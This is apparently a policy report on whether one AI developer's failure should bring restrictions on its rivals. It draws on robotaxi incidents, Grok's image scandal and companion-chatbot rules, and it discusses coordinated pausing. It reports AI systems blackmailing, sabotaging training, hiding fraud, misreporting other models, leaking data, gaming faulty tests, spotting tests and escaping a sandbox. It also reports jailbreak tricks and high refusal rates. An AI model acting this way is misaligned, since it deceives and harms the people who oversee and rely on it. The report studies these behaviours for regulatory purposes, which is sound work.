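| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (Anthropic) | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% | 78% | 100% |
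| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 0% | 44% |

A regulator who knew only that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail would have been right to suspect other developers' models, since six of the nine tested did the same in more than half of their runs. But knowing the developer was little help in predicting a model's blackmail rate, as Anthropic's own models ranged from 10% to 96%. The same behaviour could also have different causes, so a remedy for one model might do nothing for another. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 both blackmailed the executive in at least 80% of runs in the first version, but without the goal conflict Opus 4 still did so in 86% of runs and GPT-4.1 in none.

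Anthropic also ran versions with neither a threat nor a goal conflict. No model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick, once in 100 runs. The comparison between developers is less reliable, because Anthropic had refined the scenarios on two of its own models. It did not look for scenarios in which rivals' models would misbehave and Claude would not.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

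In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. One set of tests ran each model 100 times through each of 13 simulated jobs that tempted it to break a promise, hide a failure or sabotage its work. OpenAI found "almost no difference between providers" in the average rate of such behaviour, but larger differences between models from the same company. At both companies, the highest and lowest rates came from *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

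Without web search, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of factual questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini seldom declined, gave more right answers and made more things up. In one of the tests, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. The underlying weakness was therefore similar, but Claude users would have seen more refusals and OpenAI users more false answers.

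In another test, the models were told to act as mathematics tutors who never reveal the answer, and then faced tricks meant to make them reveal it. The two best models failed on different tricks. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood appeals to authority and sympathy, but often gave in when a user claimed that the rules had changed. OpenAI's o3 tended to do the reverse. A regulator who tested one of them only with the tricks that beat the other might wrongly conclude that it was sound. Some tricks worked on almost every model, however, and one calm request from a user posing as a fellow tutor beat all but one.

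Anthropic found larger differences in its half of the exchange. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often cooperated with misuse, including requests about making drugs. These differences were between OpenAI's own models. OpenAI also warned against strictly comparing its results. It had built most of the deception tests around its own smaller models, and in one test its automatic grader wrongly marked down Claude's answers more often than its own models' answers.

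### How the pattern changed in a year

By 2026, developers' models differed much more in the blackmail scenario. *From 8B to Frontier*, a study of 22 models from nine developers, found that the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI used blackmail in 0% to 1% of runs, compared with 95% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 99% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The flaw had been common to most leading developers but now apparently affected only some of them. The low rates may be partly due to models having learned to recognize a famous test, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the situation as a test in all 100 of its runs.

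In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote new scenarios and tested them on models from six developers. Most of the figures in the table come from 20 runs per model, but the mislabelling figures come from 90 calls per model.

| Behaviour | Most frequent in | Least frequent in |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging a training run the model objected to | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs | Ten of the 12 models, none in 200 runs |
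| Altering company records to hide a founder's fraud | DeepSeek V4, all 20 runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none |
| Misreporting another model's conduct to influence its training | Five Claude models, 62% to 86% of calls | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1% of calls |
| Sending confidential safety results outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 runs | Six models, none |

No developer's models did worst on every test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst on sabotage but best on honest labelling. Gemini 3 Flash altered records in 13 of 20 runs and its successor did so in none, so findings about one version may not hold for the next.

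The zero scores are less reassuring than they look, because a model that misbehaved 15% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they searched for failures in particular models and kept the scenarios that produced them, so another model may have scored low only because nobody had found the scenarios in which it fails. The labelling scenario, for instance, used refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

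### Cheating among teams of agents

An *agent* is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. The instructions prohibited bypassing the test but allowed agents to report it. In the first experiment, 720 agents worked alone. Some saw only the task, and others also saw a working cheat, presented as an anonymous snippet, a teammate's accepted work, or accepted work with a higher score. In the next experiment, teams of 4 and 16 agents worked through 17 problems over three rounds and could see after each round which submissions the system had accepted.

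Agents copied cheats that had worked. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), 94% of agents in one team experiment cheated after seeing a colleague's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even when a reviewing AI rejected almost every cheat, 59 of 172 agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after a cheat was planted.

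Vaid used six frontier models, but the first 14 of the 17 experiments used only one. The comparison between models comes mainly from a later experiment, which showed each of the others an accepted cheat 84 times. Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the faulty test all 84 times, while other models were much more easily influenced. The tendency is therefore not a fixed feature of the technology, and the very high figures don't represent an average for all developers.

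Similar behaviour has appeared outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that 14% of 100 Google DeepMind agents cheated on mathematical proofs despite instructions not to. One agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols, and others picked up the trick from a shared library of all accepted proofs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that picked up exploits from one another on a message board, and compares this with an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos at the UK's AI Security Institute. The foundation cautions that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so nobody knows how much they influenced each other.

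One company's failure can spread to its rivals' products through copying, even if the systems have little in common. If agents from several companies worked from the same record and one cheated, the others could copy it. Officials could then limit the harm by changing what the record stores, without restricting every company.

### From a shared tendency to a shared failure

If two companies' models show the same tendency, both can misbehave under the same pressure, but their products won't necessarily do so. Companies add filters, instructions and limits on what a model may do, and customers add their own. When Anthropic explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. *From 8B to Frontier* found that similar safety instructions cut the rate for DeepSeek V4 Flash from 95% to 10%. Two businesses using the same model could therefore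 face very different risks.

Use matters as well. As with robotaxi fleets of different sizes, a clean record means little for a model that few people use.

Tests can also make models look safer than they are. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test, the model used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. By the following summer Lynch and colleagues had cited a milder real case, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

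A failed test at one company is therefore a good reason to run the same scenario, with variations, on its rivals' models and in the products people use. If a rival's model also fails, officials have evidence against that rival in particular. A pass is weaker evidence in the rival's favor, because the scenario may have been written around another company's model.

### How people judge other AIs after one misbehaves

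In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants to study what people conclude when a government's AI system makes a mistake. The experiments covered areas such as welfare benefits and law enforcement. People who learned of an AI's failure generalised it to other AI systems more broadly than people who learned of a human official's failure generalised it to other officials. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as a uniform group while recognising that humans vary.

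*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) extended the question from mistakes to misconduct. In its first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a person or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it installed ordinary software. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely both the assistant and assistants of its kind were to behave immorally.

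The sabotage raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general by 1.19 points and for human assistants in general by 0.82. The difference could easily be due to chance, so this experiment found no double standard.

The second experiment, with 684 participants, named the assistant Ezal and asked about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table shows the average ratings for immoral behaviour.

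| Who participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI assistant | 2.38 | 5.17 | +2.79 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| The human assistant | 2.70 | 5.58 | +2.88 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 (not significant) |

When an AI assistant misbehaved, participants' rating of AIs in general fell about two-fifths as much as their rating of that assistant, and they thought AIs in general deserved less moral concern. When a human assistant misbehaved, participants' rating of people in general barely fell.

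"Double standard" is a slightly misleading name for this. Even after the sabotage, participants expected less immorality from AIs in general than from humans in general. AIs started with a much better rating, so their rating had more room to drop. People also have a lifetime of evidence about humans and much less about AIs, so it's reasonable for a single case to change their view of AIs more.

Both experiments used an invented story and measured opinions immediately, so they can't show whether the effect lasts or changes what people buy or vote for. Manoli and colleagues tested only one workplace and did not test why the blame spread. They also excluded about a fifth of their recruits, mainly for incomplete answers or failed comprehension and attention checks. Their results support Longoni and colleagues' finding for AIs as a whole, but not for the narrower comparison between chatbot assistants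 and human ones.

The biggest gap in these experiments for regulators is that participants judged AIs as a group and never compared named companies. People who distrust "AIs" after reading about Ezal might still distinguish between Google's and OpenAI's products, as Trout expects ordinary users to do. The experiments show how a reputation commons could form among AI companies, but not how far one already exists.

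### Where people generalise too much and too little

People seem to generalise too much from deliberate misconduct. Participants who read about one treacherous AI office assistant thought worse of all AIs, a category that includes spam filters and medical scanners. But when Lynch and colleagues tested 12 frontier models, hidden sabotage was common in one, happened once in another, and did not appear in the rest. After a scandal over deliberate misconduct by one AI, public pressure for a sector-wide response could easily exceed what the tests support.

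According to the subtitle of Longoni and colleagues' paper, people overgeneralise from the errors of government AI systems. Whether they do depends on whether the systems share a supplier, which residents can seldom find out.

People who work with AI may generalise too little about ordinary errors of fact and judgement. Kim and colleagues point out that researchers often use one company's model to mark another's work, assuming that a different model gives an independent opinion. When they tested this, the marking model tended to accept wrong answers that it shared, and so overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. Someone who checks one chatbot's answer against another's faces the same problem. Agreement between two companies' models is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated experts, and the results on accuracy suggest that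 this evidence could weaken further as models improve.

These quieter failures are also less likely to make people demand restrictions, because no single company is at the centre of them. Each applicant who got no interviews in the simulated job market would have seen 20 separate rejections. Only someone who could compare the employers' decisions would have noticed that the models were making the same choices.

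Company names and public alarm are therefore poor ways to decide which systems resemble the one that failed. This matters for coordinated pausing, which would halt work on "similar" models but does not define "similar".

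## How regulators have responded to AI incidents so far

Robotaxis are the closest thing to a direct comparison between restricting one company and restricting the whole sector, because China and California responded differently after one company's driverless cars failed on public roads.

### The Wuhan outage and the freeze

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan, some in the fast lane of busy highways. Passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes, and witnesses saw at least three accidents, according to Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026). Police reported no injuries. One passenger said the car's emergency button kept cutting him off and that he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, 凤凰网 reported. So Baidu's remote support failed as well as its cars, and a rival might share one of these weaknesses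 without the other.

Baidu stopped taking orders across Wuhan the next day. When the three ministries ordered local self-inspections on 14 April, Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reported the campaign without mentioning any freeze on permits. Bloomberg reported the freeze two weeks later, citing unnamed people. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the ministries did not respond to questions and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

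The freeze was almost certainly real. WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, acknowledged "the recent halt on new self-driving approvals" on a 13 May investor call and called it a short-term adjustment (WeRide, 2026). Its exact terms are less certain. Bloomberg's sources said that no company could add cars, but Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) found in late May that Pony AI and WeRide had added hundreds of cars that year and were keeping their expansion targets. According to an AI-written summary published with Caixin's article, Pony AI added about 250 cars in the two months to 24 May, a period that overlaps with the freeze. The companies may have been using permits they already held. Either way, the freeze probably held back new cities and pilot projects more than it did existing fleets.

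Officials finished reviewing the industry in late June, and some cities were issuing permits again by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Momenta, one of the first companies to get one, could only run tests in Shenzhen. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) says each city still had to make its own safety assessment before issuing permits. By October the carmaker Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). Baidu's cars were back in three Wuhan districts by early August. Baidu, the company that failed, therefore lost its largest Chinese market for four months, while its rivals went without new permits for about three.

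In early April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the city would publish its findings. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. Officials may know whether the review found the same weakness in other fleets, but outsiders cannot check. That information could also have helped foreign regulators, since Baidu was preparing to launch in Britain and Switzerland (Malik, 2026, *BIDU Stock In For A Rough Ride*).

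### Whether China's operators were comparable

There was some reason to suspect that operators shared a weakness. Three months before the Wuhan outage, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out the traffic signals, and Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and obstructed emergency vehicles. Gioino calls this the closest American parallel. The head of the city's emergency department complained that police and firefighters had to move the cars themselves. The Wuhan outage was caused by a cloud failure rather than a power cut, but both fleets reacted by stopping where they were. That is safe for one car on a quiet street but becomes dangerous when a hundred cars do it on a highway. Other operators may well have made the same design choice, and China's draft standard on lost communications addresses part of the problem.

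Companies may also have shared a supplier. In December 2025 a robotaxi run by the Chinese company Hello seriously injured two pedestrians in Zhuzhou. OECD's *Robotaxi Accident in Zhuzhou Injures Two Pedestrians, Sparks Regulatory Concerns* (2025), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes the car as developed by Baidu. If so, an order naming only Baidu could have missed cars using its technology under another brand. Hu, in *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis*, links the freeze to both the Zhuzhou accident and the Wuhan outage.

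But the freeze does not show that officials believed the cars shared a flaw. They had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, when no cars had malfunctioned, after Wuhan residents protested that Baidu's robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work. The Star describes that freeze as an attempt to calm the public, and says that in 2026 Beijing was still weighing anger over lost jobs. If officials were again trying to calm the public, the similarity between Baidu's cars and WeRide's may have mattered little.

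WeRide's chief executive reportedly warned against blanket crackdowns and recommended the approach used in aviation. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the suggestion is workable because the American same-type-design rule would have covered every car running the failed software, whoever operated it, and no others.

### How far rivals' shares fell

News of the freeze reached the markets on 29 April, and reports conflict on how rivals' shares reacted. Bloomberg gives the smallest fall, about 2% for both companies. Alvarez (2026), in *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan*, gives much larger falls in the same market. Malik covers overnight trading in the United States, where both companies are also listed. Andriyanto, in *Baidu Robotaxi Slides 4%, Mercedes Hit by China Q1 Slump*, gives the largest fall.

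| Report | Baidu | Pony AI | WeRide | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Star (Bloomberg) | up to 3.9% | about 2% | about 2% | Hong Kong, during the day |
| Alvarez | 2.8% | 5.5% | 4.7% | Hong Kong, time not given |
| Malik | 2% | 5.7% | 2.8% | United States, overnight |
| Andriyanto | 4% | 7% | 3% | Hong Kong for Baidu, not stated for the others |

These figures mostly come from different hours and exchanges, so they can all be roughly right. The 2% figure was probably an early one. The rivals lost about 2% to 7%, with Pony AI probably losing more than WeRide. None of the figures is an abnormal return, because none is adjusted for the market's movement that day.

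Robotaxis are a small part of Baidu's business and most of Pony AI's, so the same bad news about robotaxis should move Pony AI's shares further. The rivals' larger falls therefore don't show that investors blamed them more than Baidu. By 29 April, Baidu's shares had gained about 17% from a low at the end of March, which suggests that the outage itself had not badly shaken investors. The rivals' shares fell that day because of the regulators' response.

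### Cruise and Waymo in California

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service. It said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had at first shown officials video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

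After California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, Waymo kept operating, and within five months the state had let it extend its paid service to Los Angeles. The department's complaint that Cruise had not been candid was no reason to restrict other companies. But another company's car might also have pulled over with someone underneath it, as Cruise's did because of a software error, and the department did not make Waymo stop while it found out. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

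The case against Waymo built up more slowly. Its cars drove into closed freeway sections at least 13 times in spring 2026, six around Phoenix in April and seven around San Francisco in May, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Waymo took its cars off freeways in four regions in May, SFist (2026) reported, one day after it had suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into floods. According to the June recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, this happened on freeways because the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

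In November, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, the day after three cars drove into another closure, according to Popa. The department restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incursions had continued despite the earlier restriction and repairs (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

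Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, which went further than the order required. It had offered them in five areas, three of them outside the state (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had no legal obligation to take its cars off freeways in Phoenix and Miami. It presumably expected them to make the same mistakes there, and it was better placed than any regulator to judge that.

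### Comparing the two countries

| | Baidu, 2026 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | One outage stopped over 100 cars | One car dragged a pedestrian, followed by a dispute over disclosure | Cars repeatedly entered closed work zones, even after a recall |
| Restriction on that company | No service in Wuhan for four months | No driverless cars in California, never lifted | No driverless cars on California freeways until it proves they are safe there |
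| Restriction on rivals | No new permits for about three months | None | None |
| Effect on rivals | Shares fell, services continued | Waymo expanded | None reported |

China's broad restrictions and California's narrow ones can't be compared as if they were an experiment, because too much else differed. Officials in California knew far more when they acted. By November 2026 Waymo had explained in its recall notice why its cars entered work zones, and the cars had continued to enter them. In China, a large fleet had failed and nobody had publicly explained why. A careful regulator could have applied the same rule to both cases and issued a narrow order in California and a broad one in China.

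The two governments also had different legal powers and faced different pressures. China had several companies running similar services in its big cities. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only a year before the ban, so California's freeways probably had few other services like it to restrict. Chinese officials were worried about taxi drivers as well as passengers.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether the freeze made anyone safer. To find out, we would need to know how often Pony AI's and WeRide's cars crashed or stalled before and after it, and how often the cars of Waymo's competitors did so over the same period. No government has published those figures. The results of China's self-inspections are also unknown, so the review may have led Pony AI to find and fix a serious fault, or the company may only have completed the paperwork.

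### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. It did the same with some photographs of children, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

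Authorities quickly took action against the one company involved. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and the European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. By then X had said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia had both lifted their blocks by the start of February.

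The rules for every provider took longer. The most important is an amendment to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed changing the Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify it and postpone some of its duties, and that proposal did not mention sexual images. After the Grok scandal, both the European Parliament and the member states added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They reached a deal in May 2026 that gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply with the ban. It covers tools built for the purpose and general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards. The same package postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems by more than a year.

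Britain also responded with measures that apply to everyone, some of which it had already prepared. In 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. The case also exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act, which does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom could investigate X as a social network but said it therefore could not investigate the images people made on Grok's separate app. The government promised to close that gap for all chatbots.

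xAI was partly to blame. It had marketed a "spicy" setting for Grok's image and video tool, and the link to X meant that the pictures appeared in public, often in reply to the woman herself. Its rivals had not made those choices, but other tools could also undress people in photographs. WIRED reported in December 2025 that users were getting Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures, and small "nudify" apps had sold the service for years. Blocking Grok dealt with xAI's choices but not with these other tools, so the later ban on all providers had a separate, sound basis.

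### Companion chatbots and teenagers

A *companion chatbot* is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI denies responsibility.

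No American regulator ordered either company to stop. The first large federal step came in September 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children. The seven were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, and several of them had faced no such lawsuit. The orders did not restrict the products. In the worked example, this kind of sector-wide inspection did best when comparability was uncertain, although this one relies on what the companies choose to record.

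States then passed laws for all providers. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect the following January. It requires operators to have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

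On the same day, the governor vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared it would amount to a complete ban for young people. The lasting rule that applied to every company was therefore much milder than some legislators wanted.

The companies changed their products as well. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. OpenAI added parental controls a month after the California family sued. Meta, which was not a defendant in either family's case, announced in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. Meta had other reasons to act, including criticism of its own chatbots, so its pause is at most suggestive evidence that one company's failure makes its rivals more careful.

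### Do emergency orders fall on one company and lasting rules on all?

The Cruise, Waymo and Grok cases suggest that one company's failure does trigger restrictions on the whole sector. In each case, the urgent order named one company. But the rules that followed the Cruise and Grok incidents, California's autonomous vehicle rules and the amended AI Act respectively, also apply to companies that did nothing wrong.

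There are exceptions in both directions. China's freeze was urgent but covered the whole industry. For companion chatbots, regulators issued no urgent order, and the first federal inquiry covered seven companies. Lasting measures can also single out one company. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for security for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Cruise's suspension was meant to last only until the company proved its cars safe, but it became permanent.

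Where regulators have restricted one company and legislators the whole sector, the law explains much of the difference. An emergency power usually attaches to a permit or a named provider, and in the first days officials have evidence against only one company. The US Constitution forbids legislators to punish a named party by statute, and a law aimed at one chatbot would be useless once a new company copied the chatbot. California officials might have suspended Cruise alone even if they had strongly suspected that Waymo's cars had the same flaw, so the pattern is weak evidence of what regulators believe about a company's rivals.

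Sector-wide rules have taken months or years to follow an incident. California's new rules for autonomous vehicles came two and a half years after the Cruise accident. The state's chatbot law took effect almost two years after the Florida death, and the EU's ban about eleven months after the Grok scandal began. In the meantime, rivals with the same flaw could carry on as before. Several of the lasting rules were also under way before the incidents. Britain's offence was already law before anyone misused Grok in this way, and SB 243 was before California's legislature months before the family sued OpenAI. Failures seem to speed up rules that officials or legislators have already prepared more often than they prompt new ones, which may be why the chatbot laws deal with reminders and warnings and mostly leave the design of the models alone.

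California's 2026 rules let officials restrict every driverless car operator at once without waiting for a new law. During a public safety incident, officials can close an area to driverless cars. Cars inside must leave and no others may enter, whichever company runs them, but only a company whose cars disobey may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to the California DMV. Officials could write the rule this way because they had decided in advance what would trigger it.

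## Proposals to restrict all frontier developers when one fails

Frontier AI has no rule like the one that lets California clear driverless cars from an area. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was still testing broke out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). No law required other developers to stop work or check their own models. Alaga and Schuett had already described what such a rule might involve in *Coordinated pausing* (2023).

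### From a failed test to resumed work

The scheme starts with *dangerous capabilities evaluations*, which test whether a model could, for example, find unknown security flaws in software, manipulate people or help someone make a biological weapon. A model fails if it is too good at the task, so the halt can come before anyone is hurt, which was not possible at Bhopal or in Wuhan.

Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails stops training and releasing it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already on sale and withholds related research papers. Developers cannot restrict a model whose files anyone can download, so participating developers would have to stop publishing the files of their most advanced models.

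The other developers then hear of the failure and stop the same kinds of work. During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer, perhaps with an outside auditor's help. Alaga and Schuett would like a third party to oversee this process. They doubt that rival developers could help, because of antitrust law and trade secrets.

Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold. This threshold might be stricter than the one that started the pause, with harder and more varied tests, so that a model that narrowly failed could not just scrape through soon afterwards.

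Unlike a general moratorium, coordinated pausing requires nothing of developers until a model fails a test, so a developer that thinks the danger is remote can agree to it without expecting to have to pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute used an open letter to ask all developers to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

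In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that a developer should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities in its own model. We can infer little from this about whether they would support stopping one company because of another's results.

### Four ways to run the scheme

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer stop.

| Version | How rivals learn of a failure | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
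|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Published test results | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Agreement between developers | The developer tells them | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required by law | A regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

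They like the voluntary version least, although it is the easiest to start. Developers can choose lenient tests or withhold bad results, and a single company that doesn't pause may be enough to cause serious harm. A contract is stronger, but a company can break it and pay the penalty. If ignoring a pause would earn a developer $2 billion and the penalty is $500 million, the developer still gains $1.5 billion. They suggest tying penalties to revenue and asking cloud companies to cut off computing power during a pause.

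They think a shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what would work and what developers might accept. The auditor would run the same tests on every developer and could check whether they kept their promises. The Frontier Model Forum could play a smaller role by requiring its members to promise to pause, much as the chemical makers' association required its members to adopt Responsible Care.

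Keeping a single auditor would be difficult, though. Auditing is profitable, so competitors would enter the business, and developers would have reason to hire the most lenient one. An auditor that halted a client's work could also expect a lawsuit over the lost income. Alaga and Schuett point out that, with several auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause so that it could catch up. A leading developer could also report a false failure to hold back the companies behind it. Publishing the tests and protecting whistleblowers would make either kind of abuse riskier.

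They conclude that the law should eventually require testing and pausing. A regulator could fine developers that refused, and elected governments would have a say in a decision with large public consequences. But legislation is slow, and developers would lobby to weaken it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports part of this. He argued in June 2026 that government should require testing and be able to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That power would apply to the dangerous model and would not by itself stop a rival's.

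### The two missing definitions

The scheme depends on two definitions that Alaga and Schuett do not supply. They say that defining how dangerous a result must be to start a pause is "beyond the scope of this paper", and they leave open which models count as "similar" to the one that failed. They list architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria for similarity, but do not choose between them or set limits.

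The second gap matters more for this question, because the definition of "similar" decides whether the restrictions cover one firm or the whole sector. If every model above a certain size counts, one failure stops all frontier developers. If only models with the same architecture and data count, it may stop nobody else, since rivals keep those details secret. Developers would also argue about the definition during the emergency, with billions of dollars at stake.

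Size and company name would be poor criteria, since the blackmail experiments found wide differences between models of comparable ability, even from the same developer. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a more careful test for a related purpose. It lets a developer do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The newer model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known difference in design or safeguards that would raise the risk. But the developer must know the older model well, and developers seldom know a rival's model that well.

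The argument for assuming that developers' models are similar is stronger when the trigger is a capability rather than a defect. Defects like the one that stalled Baidu's cars are unintended, so competitors may not share them. But frontier developers are all trying to build models that are better at programming and biology, so if one model becomes able to design a dangerous pathogen, its competitors' next models probably will too. Developers may differ in how well they stop customers from using that ability and thieves from taking the model. A regulator could therefore reasonably presume that the capability is shared, and then check each developer's safeguards separately.

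### Would a pause make anyone safer?

Unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, so a model can harm outsiders before its developer sells it to anyone. This weakens the objection, reasonable in 2023, that there is no need to stop training a dangerous model because it does little harm while its developer keeps it private.

A pause may also lead to a sudden jump in ability when it ends, because developers could keep improving their methods on smaller models and then apply everything at once. Alaga and Schuett want the restrictions to slow such research as well as releases. That is hard to do without slowing safety work, because some techniques improve both safety and ability. Training a model on human ratings, for instance, makes it both better behaved and more useful.

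They also think the worry that American pauses would help Chinese developers catch up is overblown, because pauses would be short, American export controls limit China's access to chips, and Chinese companies have less incentive to build frontier models for fear of their own government. The last reason looks weak now that DeepSeek and Alibaba compete near the frontier. The first may conflict with the scheme's aim, since a pause too short for a rival to catch up may also be too short for safety researchers to learn much.

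Testing can go wrong. Developers may train models to pass the tests, or release a version that differs from the one the auditor saw, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4. Some tests are hazardous because testers have to coax the model into the dangerous behavior they are testing for. If test results trigger pauses and later look harmless, people may ignore a justified pause.

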